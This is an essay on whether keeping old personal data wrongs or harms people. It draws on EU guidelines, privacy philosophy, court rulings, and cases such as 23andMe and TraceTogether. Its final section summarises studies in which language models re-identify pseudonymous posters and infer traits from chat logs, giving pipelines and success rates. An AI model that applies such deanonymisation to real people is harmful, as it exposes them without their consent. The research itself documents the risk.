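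The board is strictest about storage. A holder that relies on the GDPR's longer storage period for research doesn't need a complete plan, but it must name at least an area of research. The board doesn't allow storage for "generic scientific research purposes". The research must be reasonably foreseeable, and the holder must explain how it expects to use the data, keep only the categories it needs, and regularly review whether it still needs them. These conditions remove most of the freedom that the longer period seemed to give. The longer period wouldn't help the running company, which had no field of research in mind when the accounts closed.

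The board applies similar limits to broad consent. A form that mentions only "scientific research" is too vague, but one that names oncology or criminology can be specific enough, as can one that names an expected result, such as better treatments from genetic research. Holders must publish detailed information as projects develop and give people a way to follow them, such as a newsletter. They should also consider an independent oversight body, controls on access or an expiry date. Before each project, they must check that it falls within the area participants agreed to and within what participants would reasonably expect, and ask for consent again if it doesn't.

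In one of the board's examples, several university hospitals pool coded patient records for research in a list of medical disciplines. An ethics committee must approve each project, and the hospitals announce every project online. Consent covers data from five years of treatment, after which the hospitals ask returning patients to consent to another five. Researchers can keep using the older data for a fixed further period. Under rules like these, a committee would have had to ask whether the Arizona researchers' study of migration belonged in a project about diabetes.

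The guidelines are still in the consultation version that the EDPB adopted on 15 April 2026. Sidley's *Scientific Research and the GDPR* (2026), a law firm's note, expected further refinements after the consultation closed on 25 June. A final text may take some time, since the board took just over two years to finalise its guidelines on legitimate interest after adopting the consultation version.

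### Can consent to unknown uses be informed?

A critic can argue that people can't give informed consent to something nobody can describe. A donor who agrees to "research in medical genetics" doesn't know which studies will use her sample or what they may reveal about her, so the critic would say she hasn't consented to any of them.

Defenders of broad consent can reply that people often agree to an arrangement for making decisions without knowing what the decisions will be. Someone who gives her brother power of attorney doesn't know which bills he will pay, but she knows who will decide, what he may decide about and how to end the arrangement. On this account, a biobank donor can consent in the same way, provided she understands the field of research, who approves projects, who may have access and what happens if she leaves.

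The reply is good, but the analogy is imperfect. The brother must act in her interests, while an ethics committee weighs her interests against the value of the research. What she agreed to can also change, because a field such as medical genetics may in twenty years include things that no reasonable person would expect today. This is a good argument for the hospitals' five-year limit. If she withdraws her consent, the guidelines require the holder to stop relying on it and to delete or anonymise the data unless the holder has another legal basis, but anything done before the withdrawal remains lawful.

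Dynamic consent gives people better information about each study, but it requires asking them repeatedly, and many will stop answering. Researchers who treat silence as refusal may be left with an unrepresentative group of enthusiasts, while those who treat it as agreement no longer have consent. The board prefers dynamic consent mainly where researchers are already in regular contact with participants, which seems right.

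Donors who give broad consent can therefore be informed about the arrangement but not about the individual studies. That is probably enough for a study that uses coded records to produce general findings, because a donor has little at stake in which study uses her records, but it is not enough for a use that could affect her directly, such as a score that her insurer sees, because she would want to know about that use before agreeing. Someone with a strict consent view may still reject broad consent entirely, but would then have to explain why a competent adult may not choose to leave such decisions to a committee.

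### Is product development research?

A company might claim the same latitude for its own products. AI developers who train on web data usually don't need this argument, because private companies often rely on legitimate interest, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) note. But research status would also bring longer storage and the presumption of compatibility, the two things a company with stockpiled data most needs.

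The board allows company projects to count as research. One of its examples is an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university. The project has outside funding that requires established methods, an ethics board reviews it, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. It counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to plan its marketing doesn't count, because its own marketing staff do the work, nobody reviews it, and the retailer keeps the results to itself. A factsheet from the EDPB (2026) suggests that holders ask whether a project is "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

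Most product development falls between these examples. In its response to the consultation, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2026), a think tank with corporate members, argues that the factors may narrow a concept that legislators deliberately made broad. It objects to factors such as peer review and publication, and says the GDPR's preamble mentions technological development and privately funded research. CIPL is right about the preamble, and a discovery about heart disease is no less valuable because a company made it. But the public has a reason to accept special treatment for research only if it can learn from the results and someone independent can check the work, neither of which is possible when a company keeps its findings secret.

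European legislators are now arguing over what counts as scientific research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that would define the term in the GDPR for the first time. The proposed definition includes technological development and allows a commercial aim. Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the two members of the European Parliament leading the work have since proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla's follows an international template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's is limited to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that training an AI system can be research, and others would rule it out.

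Member state governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, have changed course too. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a Council draft that dropped the definition. In April the Council's note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) restored a definition, based partly on the board's factors. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two must then negotiate. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, asks them to define research by its methods and not by its expected applications. That would help academics whose work has no obvious use and make it harder for a company to qualify just by promising that its product will do good.

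Even a strict definition would not fully protect the runner. Suppose the company gave its routes to a university under all the proper safeguards, and the researchers published a formula that predicts heart disease from changes in pace. An insurer could then apply the formula to any of her recent runs it could get hold of, without using her old routes. Only a rule about what insurers may do would prevent this.

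## Does stored data that nobody looks at wrong or harm anyone?

If an insurer raises a runner's premium because of her old routes, she is clearly worse off. It is harder to say whether anything bad happens to her in the years before that, while the routes sit unopened on a disk.

Philosophers often discuss this question using the example of a diary. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning to find it on a stranger's table. She saw him leave without it, kept it safe and didn't open it. The control account defines privacy as control over information about oneself, so it implies that he lost some privacy as soon as she could read the diary. On the access account, he lost none, because no one read it.

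The disagreement became political in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ were collecting internet and phone records in bulk. Critics called this a massive invasion of privacy, while NSA officials saw no threat to privacy in collecting records that analysts mostly never read. Macnish thinks the critics were assuming the control account and the agencies the access account. The critics' argument, applied to the running app, would go like this:

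1. Privacy is control over who gets information about oneself.
2. A runner loses that control when the company keeps a readable copy of her routes without her agreement.
3. She therefore loses privacy, even if nobody reads the copy.

To conclude that the company wrongs her, the critics need a further premise, that she has a right to this control.

### Macnish: no loss of privacy, but still a harm

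Macnish rejects the first premise. He feels relieved when the stranger hands back the closed diary, and he thinks the relief is justified because she has learned nothing about him. Julie Inness, who defends the control account, objects that the access account treats real violations as mere threats. She gives the example of a woman who hides under her bed from a man looking through her bedroom window. Macnish replies that the man has intruded on a private space and wrongly made her hide in her own home, but he hasn't obtained the information she hid to protect.

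Macnish does not conclude that bulk collection is harmless. Suppose the diary's owner is a public figure. The stranger hasn't opened the diary, but she guesses from his face that it contains a secret, pretends to have read it and demands £100,000. His privacy is intact, but he faces the same threat as if she had read it. Macnish considers this worse than her reading the diary out of curiosity and never telling anyone.

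Macnish also argues from risk, using the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's distinction between the person who decides to take a risk, the person who benefits and the person who bears any harm. While the owner has his diary, he is all three. Once a stranger has it, she decides what happens to it and could profit from selling its secrets, while he would suffer the consequences. Macnish thinks this arrangement encourages holders to take risks. The argument fits the running company even better, because the company kept the routes for its own benefit, while the stranger was only doing the owner a favour.

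Some of these harms occur only if the victim knows about the danger. The diary's owner has to believe the blackmailer, and citizens have to suspect surveillance before they stay away from a demonstration. Many former runners don't know that the company still has their routes, so for them only the risk remains. Macnish would count that risk as a harm too, but if the routes never leak, it seems better to say that the company wronged the runners without harming them, like Calo's driver at the red light.

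### Menges: another kind of control

In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Menges (2020) accepts that privacy is a kind of control but rejects the second premise. He argues that someone can keep that kind of control even when others could easily read her information.

Menges takes his model from the debate about free will. In a standard example, a neurosurgeon has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Obama if he shows any sign of voting for someone else. Jones votes for Obama for his own reasons, and the chip does nothing. He couldn't have done otherwise, so he lacked what Menges calls leeway control. But the vote came from his own beliefs and desires, so he had source control, and most people would hold him responsible for it.

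Menges applies the distinction to the diary. Suppose the stranger is determined to read the last entry by three o'clock and is too strong to stop. The owner returns at five to three and, unaware of her plan, asks her to read that entry because he is worried about his memory. He couldn't have stopped her, but she reads it because he asked. According to Menges, the owner keeps his privacy, since people have privacy about information if they are the right kind of source whenever it reaches someone else. Menges leaves open what makes someone the right kind of source. One possibility is that they share the information voluntarily and intentionally, and understand what they are doing.

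If nobody reads the information, it hasn't flowed to anyone, and the person still has source control. Menges therefore agrees with the NSA that people lose no privacy when nobody reads their records. He also agrees with Macnish that collecting the records may be wrong, and adds that people need protection from the power the records give an agency. This point is close to the domination argument. His account implies that the former runners keep their privacy while nobody looks at their routes, but that a runner would lose some as soon as an employee looked up where that runner lives.

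Mainz (2021), in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, objects that Menges's source control account makes privacy too easy to keep. He imagines a town whose residents are all wiretapped against their will. They choose to move into glass houses, where everyone, including the former wiretappers, can watch and hear them. On Menges's account, they gain privacy by moving because they are now the source of what others learn. That result is strange, but it doesn't affect the question of stored data that nobody looks at, since Mainz and Menges agree about unread data. They disagree about information that people willingly share.

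### Mainz and Uhrenfeldt: a right to control

Someone who invites strangers to watch her at home has less privacy, but nobody has violated her right to it. In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) therefore asked what violates the right to privacy. They rejected the access theorists' premise that the right is violated only if someone actually obtains the information.

In their main example, a man called Smith taps the phone of his neighbour Jones, who is away for several months, so there are no calls to hear. They think Smith clearly violates Jones's right even though he learns nothing, or at least nothing that explains why the tap seems so wrong.

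Mainz and Uhrenfeldt had to explain why the stranger with the diary hadn't violated the right to privacy as Smith had, and their answer depends on what "control" means. A person has what they call Negative Control over her information if she can stop anyone who tries to get at it. She has Republican Control, named after Pettit's idea of freedom, only if nobody else can get at it. The diary's owner has lost Republican Control but not Negative Control, because the stranger doesn't try to read the diary. The owner also lost it through his own forgetfulness. Smith does try to listen, and Jones can't stop him. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt held that only a loss of Negative Control violates the right, and only when someone else is responsible for the action that caused it.

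Mainz and Uhrenfeldt concluded that the NSA violates people's right to privacy by storing their information, even if no employee ever looks at it. That is the most direct support for the consent view in this debate, but it is hard to derive from their own definition. One could perhaps treat the NSA like Smith, since it collected records in order to search them. But the running company isn't trying to find out anything and has kept the routes only in case they become useful. Its former users have lost Republican Control, which Mainz and Uhrenfeldt had excluded so that their theory would give the right answer about the diary. If the stranger doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy under a control theory, then the company doesn't seem to either, at least until someone tries to open the files.

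In *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End* (2021), Mainz and Uhrenfeldt withdrew part of their earlier argument. The philosopher Lauritz Munch had imagined that Jones owns a device that could shut off Smith's wiretap but chooses not to use it. Jones has Negative Control because he can still stop Smith, yet Smith seems to violate his right to privacy anyway. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accepted this counterexample and proposed a new definition. In a footnote, they also gave up their verdict on the original wiretap. They now believed that a person's right to privacy is violated only if that person actually loses privacy, so Smith had only made a wrongful attempt. The NSA's unread records would likewise not violate the right, although collecting them might still be a wrongful attempt.

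Mainz went further in his own article. He argued that once control theorists revise their theory to handle cases like the diary, a person loses control only when someone else gets the information, so the theory has the same implications as the access account. An access theorist can then say that access explains the loss of privacy and that control adds nothing to the explanation.

### Lundgren: a right not to be put at risk

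Björn Lundgren, who defends the access account, criticised Mainz and Uhrenfeldt in *Confusion and the Role of Intuitions in the Debate on the Conception*. One of his objections is that privacy is what the right to privacy protects, so if privacy isn't a kind of control, the right can't be defined as control either. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply with the example of a stolen car. The thief possesses the car, but the owner has a right to control who possesses it, so a right to control something doesn't make that thing a kind of control. This reply seems correct, though it doesn't show that people have such a right over information.

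Lundgren also doubted that the wiretap example would persuade anyone who didn't already think of privacy as control. He argued that even someone to whom it seems wrong to make information available that nobody then reads could explain this without a right to control. They could hold instead that the right to privacy protects people against substantial risks of access.

Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, describes a hacker who breaks a cloud service's security so that anyone could read a customer's very personal files. Nobody does, but it is reasonable to think the hacker has violated the customer's right to privacy. The right could cover this case if a person can violate it either by accessing the information or by creating a risk that somebody will. Since some risk always exists, Lundgren suggests counting only substantial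 increases in risk. He presents this as an option for access theorists and doesn't decide whether they should adopt it.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply with a case in which a neighbour is about to look into a woman's bedroom. She draws her old curtains, which could easily have fallen down but don't. They think the neighbour has tried and failed to violate her right to privacy, and that calling this a violation is like calling attempted murder murder. Their objection to the label is fair, but attempted murder is still a serious crime. The comparison also doesn't quite fit the running company, which isn't attempting anything but is creating a risk, like someone who leaves a loaded gun in an unlocked drawer.

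A right against risk is probably the most useful of these proposals for judging stockpiling, because it takes into account how the company keeps the data. The company might create too little risk to wrong anyone if it removes the starts and ends of the routes, encrypts the file, and splits the key between two people. A file of complete routes that every employee can open probably creates enough risk to wrong someone. The strict view doesn't distinguish between these files, because neither has a purpose.

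### When only a program reads the data

Companies and intelligence agencies rarely leave stored data untouched. Programs index, search and score it, often without any person seeing the results. In December 2005 the American judge Richard Posner defended the NSA in *The Washington Post* by arguing that machines cannot, as such, invade privacy by collecting and processing data, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He added that sifting by computer protects privacy because it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

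Macnish assumed a human reader and left automated analysis for others to explore. He acknowledged that if a program's search counts as access, the agencies had violated the privacy of everyone whose data they searched, even on his account. Whether stockpiling data is acceptable on the access account may therefore depend on whether a program can count as a reader.

In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) distinguish weak access, in which someone or something acquires personal information, from strong access, in which an observer perceives or understands it. A surveillance camera has only weak access. They think AI agents may have strong access relatively soon if it requires understanding what the information means, but that this is less likely, though not impossible, if it requires consciousness. Posner assumes that consciousness is required.

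Both requirements have some plausibility. People mind a stranger reading their diary partly because she forms a view of them, and forming a view of someone seems to require understanding. But it may also matter that the diary's owner appears ridiculous or pitiable to somebody, which seems to require a conscious reader. Posner was writing about programs that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers. A current language model can summarise a diary and answer questions about its author's marriage, so it is much harder to say that it grasps nothing of what it reads, although philosophers disagree about whether it really understands.

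Even if Posner is right about privacy, a program can harm people without any human reading their data. Register and colleagues point out that an algorithm may use someone's information to refuse her a job or a mortgage.

In a case closer to stockpiling, a program works through the old routes overnight, estimates each runner's risk of heart disease and saves the result in a column that nobody opens. Nobody has learned anything, and no decision has followed. But an employee who would previously have needed time and expertise to infer a heart condition from the routes can now read the estimate at a glance. Processing by a program alone can therefore greatly increase the risk that Lundgren describes. It can also reduce that risk, as Posner said, if the program discards most of the records before anyone sees them.

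The estimates also pose a problem for Menges, because the runner chose to share her routes but not what someone might infer from them about her heart. The dissertation *Privacy and Machine Learning-Based Artificial Intelligence* argues that both the source-control and access definitions need revising to deal with inferred information.

### When people ask courts for money

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered whether a misleading file harms someone if the company never sends it out. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a service that compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

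He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. During the seven months that the court considered, TransUnion had sent reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, but the parties agreed that it had sent none about the other 6,332. The court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm that let them seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The majority compared the unsent files to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

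The plaintiffs also argued that the alerts had put all 8,185 people at risk. The court replied that a sufficiently serious risk can justify an order to prevent future harm, but that people seeking damages must show that the harm occurred or that the risk itself hurt them, for example by causing distress. It saw no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts. The plaintiffs had also argued that TransUnion published the alerts to its own employees and to the firms that printed its letters. In a footnote that comes close to Posner's position, the court answered that the older defamation cases generally required evidence that someone had read a document and not merely processed it.

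Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that courts had traditionally let people sue over a violation of their own rights without proving any further damage. He was in effect defending the idea that someone can be wronged without being harmed. The majority ruled that these people couldn't claim damages in a federal court, but it didn't deny that TransUnion had broken the law.

The GDPR expressly allows compensation for "non-material" damage, such as distress. In case C-300/21, decided in May 2023, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. It inferred that the claimant had a strong affinity with a particular party, but did not share this with anyone else. The claimant, who was upset and felt exposed, asked for €1,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't in itself entitle anyone to compensation, so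 the claimant had to prove damage, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. Proven distress over an inference that stayed inside the company could therefore be enough for compensation.

In case C-340/21, decided in December 2023 after a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that fear of future misuse can itself be damage, but that national judges must check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances. The next month, it decided a case very like the diary case, C-687/21. Staff at a German electronics shop had mistakenly given one customer's documents to another customer. The documents included his income and bank details, and staff recovered them within half an hour. The court held that if the other customer hadn't read the documents, the claimant could not get compensation merely because he feared that someone might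 have copied them.

Courts have since given loss of control more weight. In October 2024, the Court of Justice held that even a temporary loss of control over one's data can be non-material damage, with no further tangible consequences, if the person shows that she actually suffered it (C-200/23). Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this reasoning on 18 November 2024 to one of thousands of claims against Facebook. Strangers had used a contact-search function to link phone numbers to users' profiles, and data on about 533 million users had appeared online in 2021. The German court held that the loss of control was itself damage, even if nobody had misused the claimant's data and he felt no particular fear. It suggested that about €100 in compensation might be appropriate.

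That ruling comes closest to the control account, but it doesn't imply that a company must pay people simply because it kept their data too long. Strangers had taken and published the Facebook users' data, while only the running company holds the routes. In January 2025 the same German court rejected a claim over a single unwanted advertising email, partly because the sender hadn't revealed the recipient's address to anyone else. A former runner would probably have to show real distress about the company's own conduct, or a well-founded fear of what might happen next. The Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025, in case C-655/23, that feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them.

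A former user who doesn't know that the company still has her routes can't prove that she felt fear or distress about it, so she would probably get nothing in either legal system. This gives the company a reason not to tell her, because telling her might cause the distress she could claim for. European regulators can avoid this problem because they can fine a company for keeping data longer than its purpose requires, without showing that anyone was afraid.

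## What kept data has cost and what it has yielded

A company that keeps old data for an unknown use is betting that something valuable will turn up before something goes wrong. If something goes wrong first, the people in the files usually suffer some of the harm. Nobody knows the odds very well, because breaches, lawsuits and medical discoveries become public, but files that prove both harmless and useless do not.

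### Five dangers

Brookman and Hans, who defend limits on collection, list five dangers of holding data about people: breaches, misuse by the holder's employees, unwanted secondary use, government access, and chilled behaviour, in which people hold back because they think someone may be watching.

Breaches often expose people who left long ago. In March 2024 the American telephone company AT&T announced that data circulating on the dark web covered about 7.6 million current and 65.4 million former customers, so about nine in ten of the people affected were no longer customers. The data seemed to date from 2019 or earlier, and AT&T didn't yet know whether it had come from its own systems or a supplier's. Not all of this was stockpiling, since a telephone company has some good reasons to keep old accounts, such as unpaid bills and tax records, but those reasons expire sooner for former customers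 than for current ones.

Brookman and Hans illustrate insider misuse with a Google engineer who spied on several minors' accounts. He read their contact lists, chat transcripts and call logs, and used what he learned to manipulate them. Brookman and Hans expect such cases to affect far fewer people than a breach, but an employee may have a particular victim in mind, which a hacker with a million records usually doesn't. Deleting old data would probably not have helped these minors, since their accounts were in current use, though it would help someone like a former runner whose ex-husband works for the running company that still has her data.

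A change of policy can lead to unwanted secondary use of data. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses, promised not to share its customers' information. It then rented that information, including the age ranges of customers' children, to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, treated the retroactive change as unfair, and the company settled in 2004. Brookman and Hans point out that courts have rarely tested the agency's theory, and that a company can avoid the problem by reserving broad rights from the start. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a more recent, still unproven accusation by two users of the chatbot ChatGPT that its maker let outside companies review millions of stored conversations without users' consent.

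A government can force a company to hand over data even if the company resists. Yahoo fought an order to give the NSA access to users' communications, and lost in a secret court in 2008. Brookman and Hans consider government access arguably the most serious of the five dangers, because the people affected can do almost nothing about it and often never find out.

The evidence for chilled behaviour comes mostly from the months after Snowden's revelations in June 2013. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less often afterwards. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the news. People searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get a user into trouble with the American government.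 Both studies concern intelligence agencies, and people were reacting to the news rather than to the storage, which had been going on for years. The results are weak evidence that a runner would change her route because a fitness company keeps old files, particularly if she doesn't know that it does.

Brookman and Hans think only one of the five dangers, deliberate secondary use, is fully within the holder's control. Even then, the holder may change its mind, sell the business or go bankrupt. They conclude that deleting data is probably the most effective protection once a company has collected it.

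### When the holder's intentions did not decide the outcome

OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would normally erase a deleted conversation within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted from that day on, even if users had asked it to delete them or privacy laws might require it to.

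OpenAI appealed the order. Its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand an overreach and said only a small legal and security team could open the preserved logs. The order covered most consumer accounts but not, for example, business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

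The publishers obtained many more conversations from the logs that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that these logs held tens of billions of conversations. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the conversations that matched search terms, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. The judge distinguished the case from one about secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and nobody disputed that it was allowed to keep them. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million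 logs.

The preservation order shows that a deletion policy may not be enough, since a judge can suspend it. But the judge could not recover conversations that OpenAI had deleted before the order or had never recorded. The case also shows why a company's lawyers may prefer to keep data. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers have asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting other conversation logs.

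The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025. Hackers had obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and the bankruptcy judge thought legal claims over the breach were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances (*In re 23andMe Holding Co.*, Bankr. E.D. Mo.). The company had warned in its privacy statements since 2007 that it might transfer customers' data if it sold the business. It had also promised, in a summary in earlier versions, that it would not "sell, lease, or rent" their individual information without explicit consent.

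Bidding for 23andMe opened at $52 million, and the drug company Regeneron was ahead with $256 million when the auction closed. TTAM, a non-profit organisation that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had founded and funded, then offered $305 million. That price, about $23 for each of 13 million customers, bought the whole business and not only the data. More than 30 states objected at first. The court's privacy ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, recommended asking every customer for separate consent before the transfer. As a second choice, he suggested letting the buyer take the data but not use it until each customer agreed.

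The judge approved the sale, whose terms included an email telling customers how to delete their data. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) quotes his view that it was a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense", because much the same organisation would continue under a new owner. TTAM, the buyer, kept the existing privacy policy and agreed not to share personal information with insurers. Even so, about 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, had deleted their accounts since the bankruptcy began.

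Customers ended up with at least as much protection as before, but only because of who won the bidding. By the time of the sale, Wojcicki, the former chief executive, could influence what happened to the data only by outbidding Regeneron, a drug company. Regeneron might have been just as careful, but the customers had no say in who bought the data.

In 2020 Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, an app and a small electronic token that recorded who had been near whom, so that officials could trace people exposed to Covid-19. It designed the system for this narrow purpose. Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that the system didn't record anyone's location, stored the data encrypted on the person's own device, and deleted it after 25 days. By the time of this clarification, 78 per cent of residents were taking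 part.

Singapore's government had promised to use TraceTogether data only to contain the virus. On 4 January 2021 a minister, Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the ordinary law (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). Investigators had already used it in a murder case, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). On 5 January Balakrishnan, the minister who had given earlier assurances, admitted that he "had not thought of" the criminal procedure code when he gave them. The government acknowledged its error that week in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). In February parliament passed a law allowing police access only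 for investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking.

This is a clear case of function creep, in which a system built for one purpose gradually comes to serve others. It required only a general police power that a minister had forgotten, not bad faith. Residents had joined on different terms, though many people would approve of using the data to catch a murderer. In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, the opposition MP Giam worried that people would stop using the app and so make the epidemic harder to control, but he gave no figures. Automatic deletion limited the police more firmly than the promise did, since they could get at most 25 days of contacts from anyone's device.

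### Old text is becoming more revealing

Stored data can also become more dangerous as the tools for analyzing it improve. For years, people who posted under false names were fairly safe because identifying them took a skilled investigator hours. Language models have made this much easier.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked a language model with web search to find each person. The model named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each.

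A larger test involved matching 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model condensed each account's posts into a short biography. The researchers then searched for the 100 biographies closest in meaning to each LinkedIn profile, and other models picked the best match and gave it a confidence score. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were right, they still identified 45 per cent of the people. An older technique, adapted from one that had identified Netflix customers by their film ratings, identified 0.1 per cent. Both techniques were tested on the same accounts, so the difference came entirely from the technique. A company that had used the older one to assess the risk of keeping those posts would have concluded that there was almost none.

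Another of their experiments is closer to stockpiling. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them, and tried to find each later part among 10,000 candidates. At the same 99 per cent standard, they succeeded for about a third of the users, so an abandoned account can lead to its owner's current one. Longer histories are also easier to match. In a test on film discussions that required 90 per cent of matches to be right, they identified 3 per cent of users whose two sets of comments had one film in common, but 48 per cent of those with ten or more. So each extra year of comments a company keeps probably makes their author easier to find.

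These success rates would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who links to her LinkedIn page is not hiding, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and expect the rate of wrong matches to change less than the rate of successful ones.

People have also been identified from data that a company had tried to anonymize. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they used AI, after removing identifying details. Within weeks Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, using ordinary AI tools and a few plain instructions. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 scientists. Two groups then searched all 1,250 interviews.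 *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports verifiable evidence for 53 of them that pointed to the speaker or to a small group that included the speaker. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, confirmed 43, or 3.4 per cent.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many identifications these searches missed or got wrong, because the published data doesn't include the right answers. Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to web pages about them. The five best of the 15 set-ups they tried each named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Three models named the right person in 15 to 28 per cent without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. Masking the names of people, places and organisations did surprisingly little to prevent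 identification. In a sample of interviews where the models had identified the person before masking, at least one model still did so in 85 per cent.

The gap between 48 and 3.4 per cent is mostly due to who was studied. Wen and Li chose people with a public presence online, whereas many of Anthropic's interviewees may have left little for a search engine to find. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, so it is better read as a minimum than as the risk an ordinary person faces. Running routes are riskier still. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points of place and time singled out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records, and one morning's run contains hundreds of such points.

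The company running a service already knows who its former users are, so the greater worry for those users is what it could infer about them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users openly stated things like their age or religion, then asked a language model to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

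The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the writer was a man, and misclassified about half of the women. It labelled many Nigerians and Pakistanis as American or British because they wrote fluent English, and it placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. A company that builds profiles from old conversations can therefore harm people whether its guesses are right or wrong.

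Other experiments suggest that a model's ability to infer a trait depends heavily on the trait. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model guessed personal attributes from 240 invented conversations about mental health. Its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3 per cent of the time. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could reliably tell people's political leanings from forum posts, even posts that weren't about politics. Personality seems much harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models judged from real conversations whether someone was outgoing, and two of them agreed with the person's own answers about as often as chance would predict.

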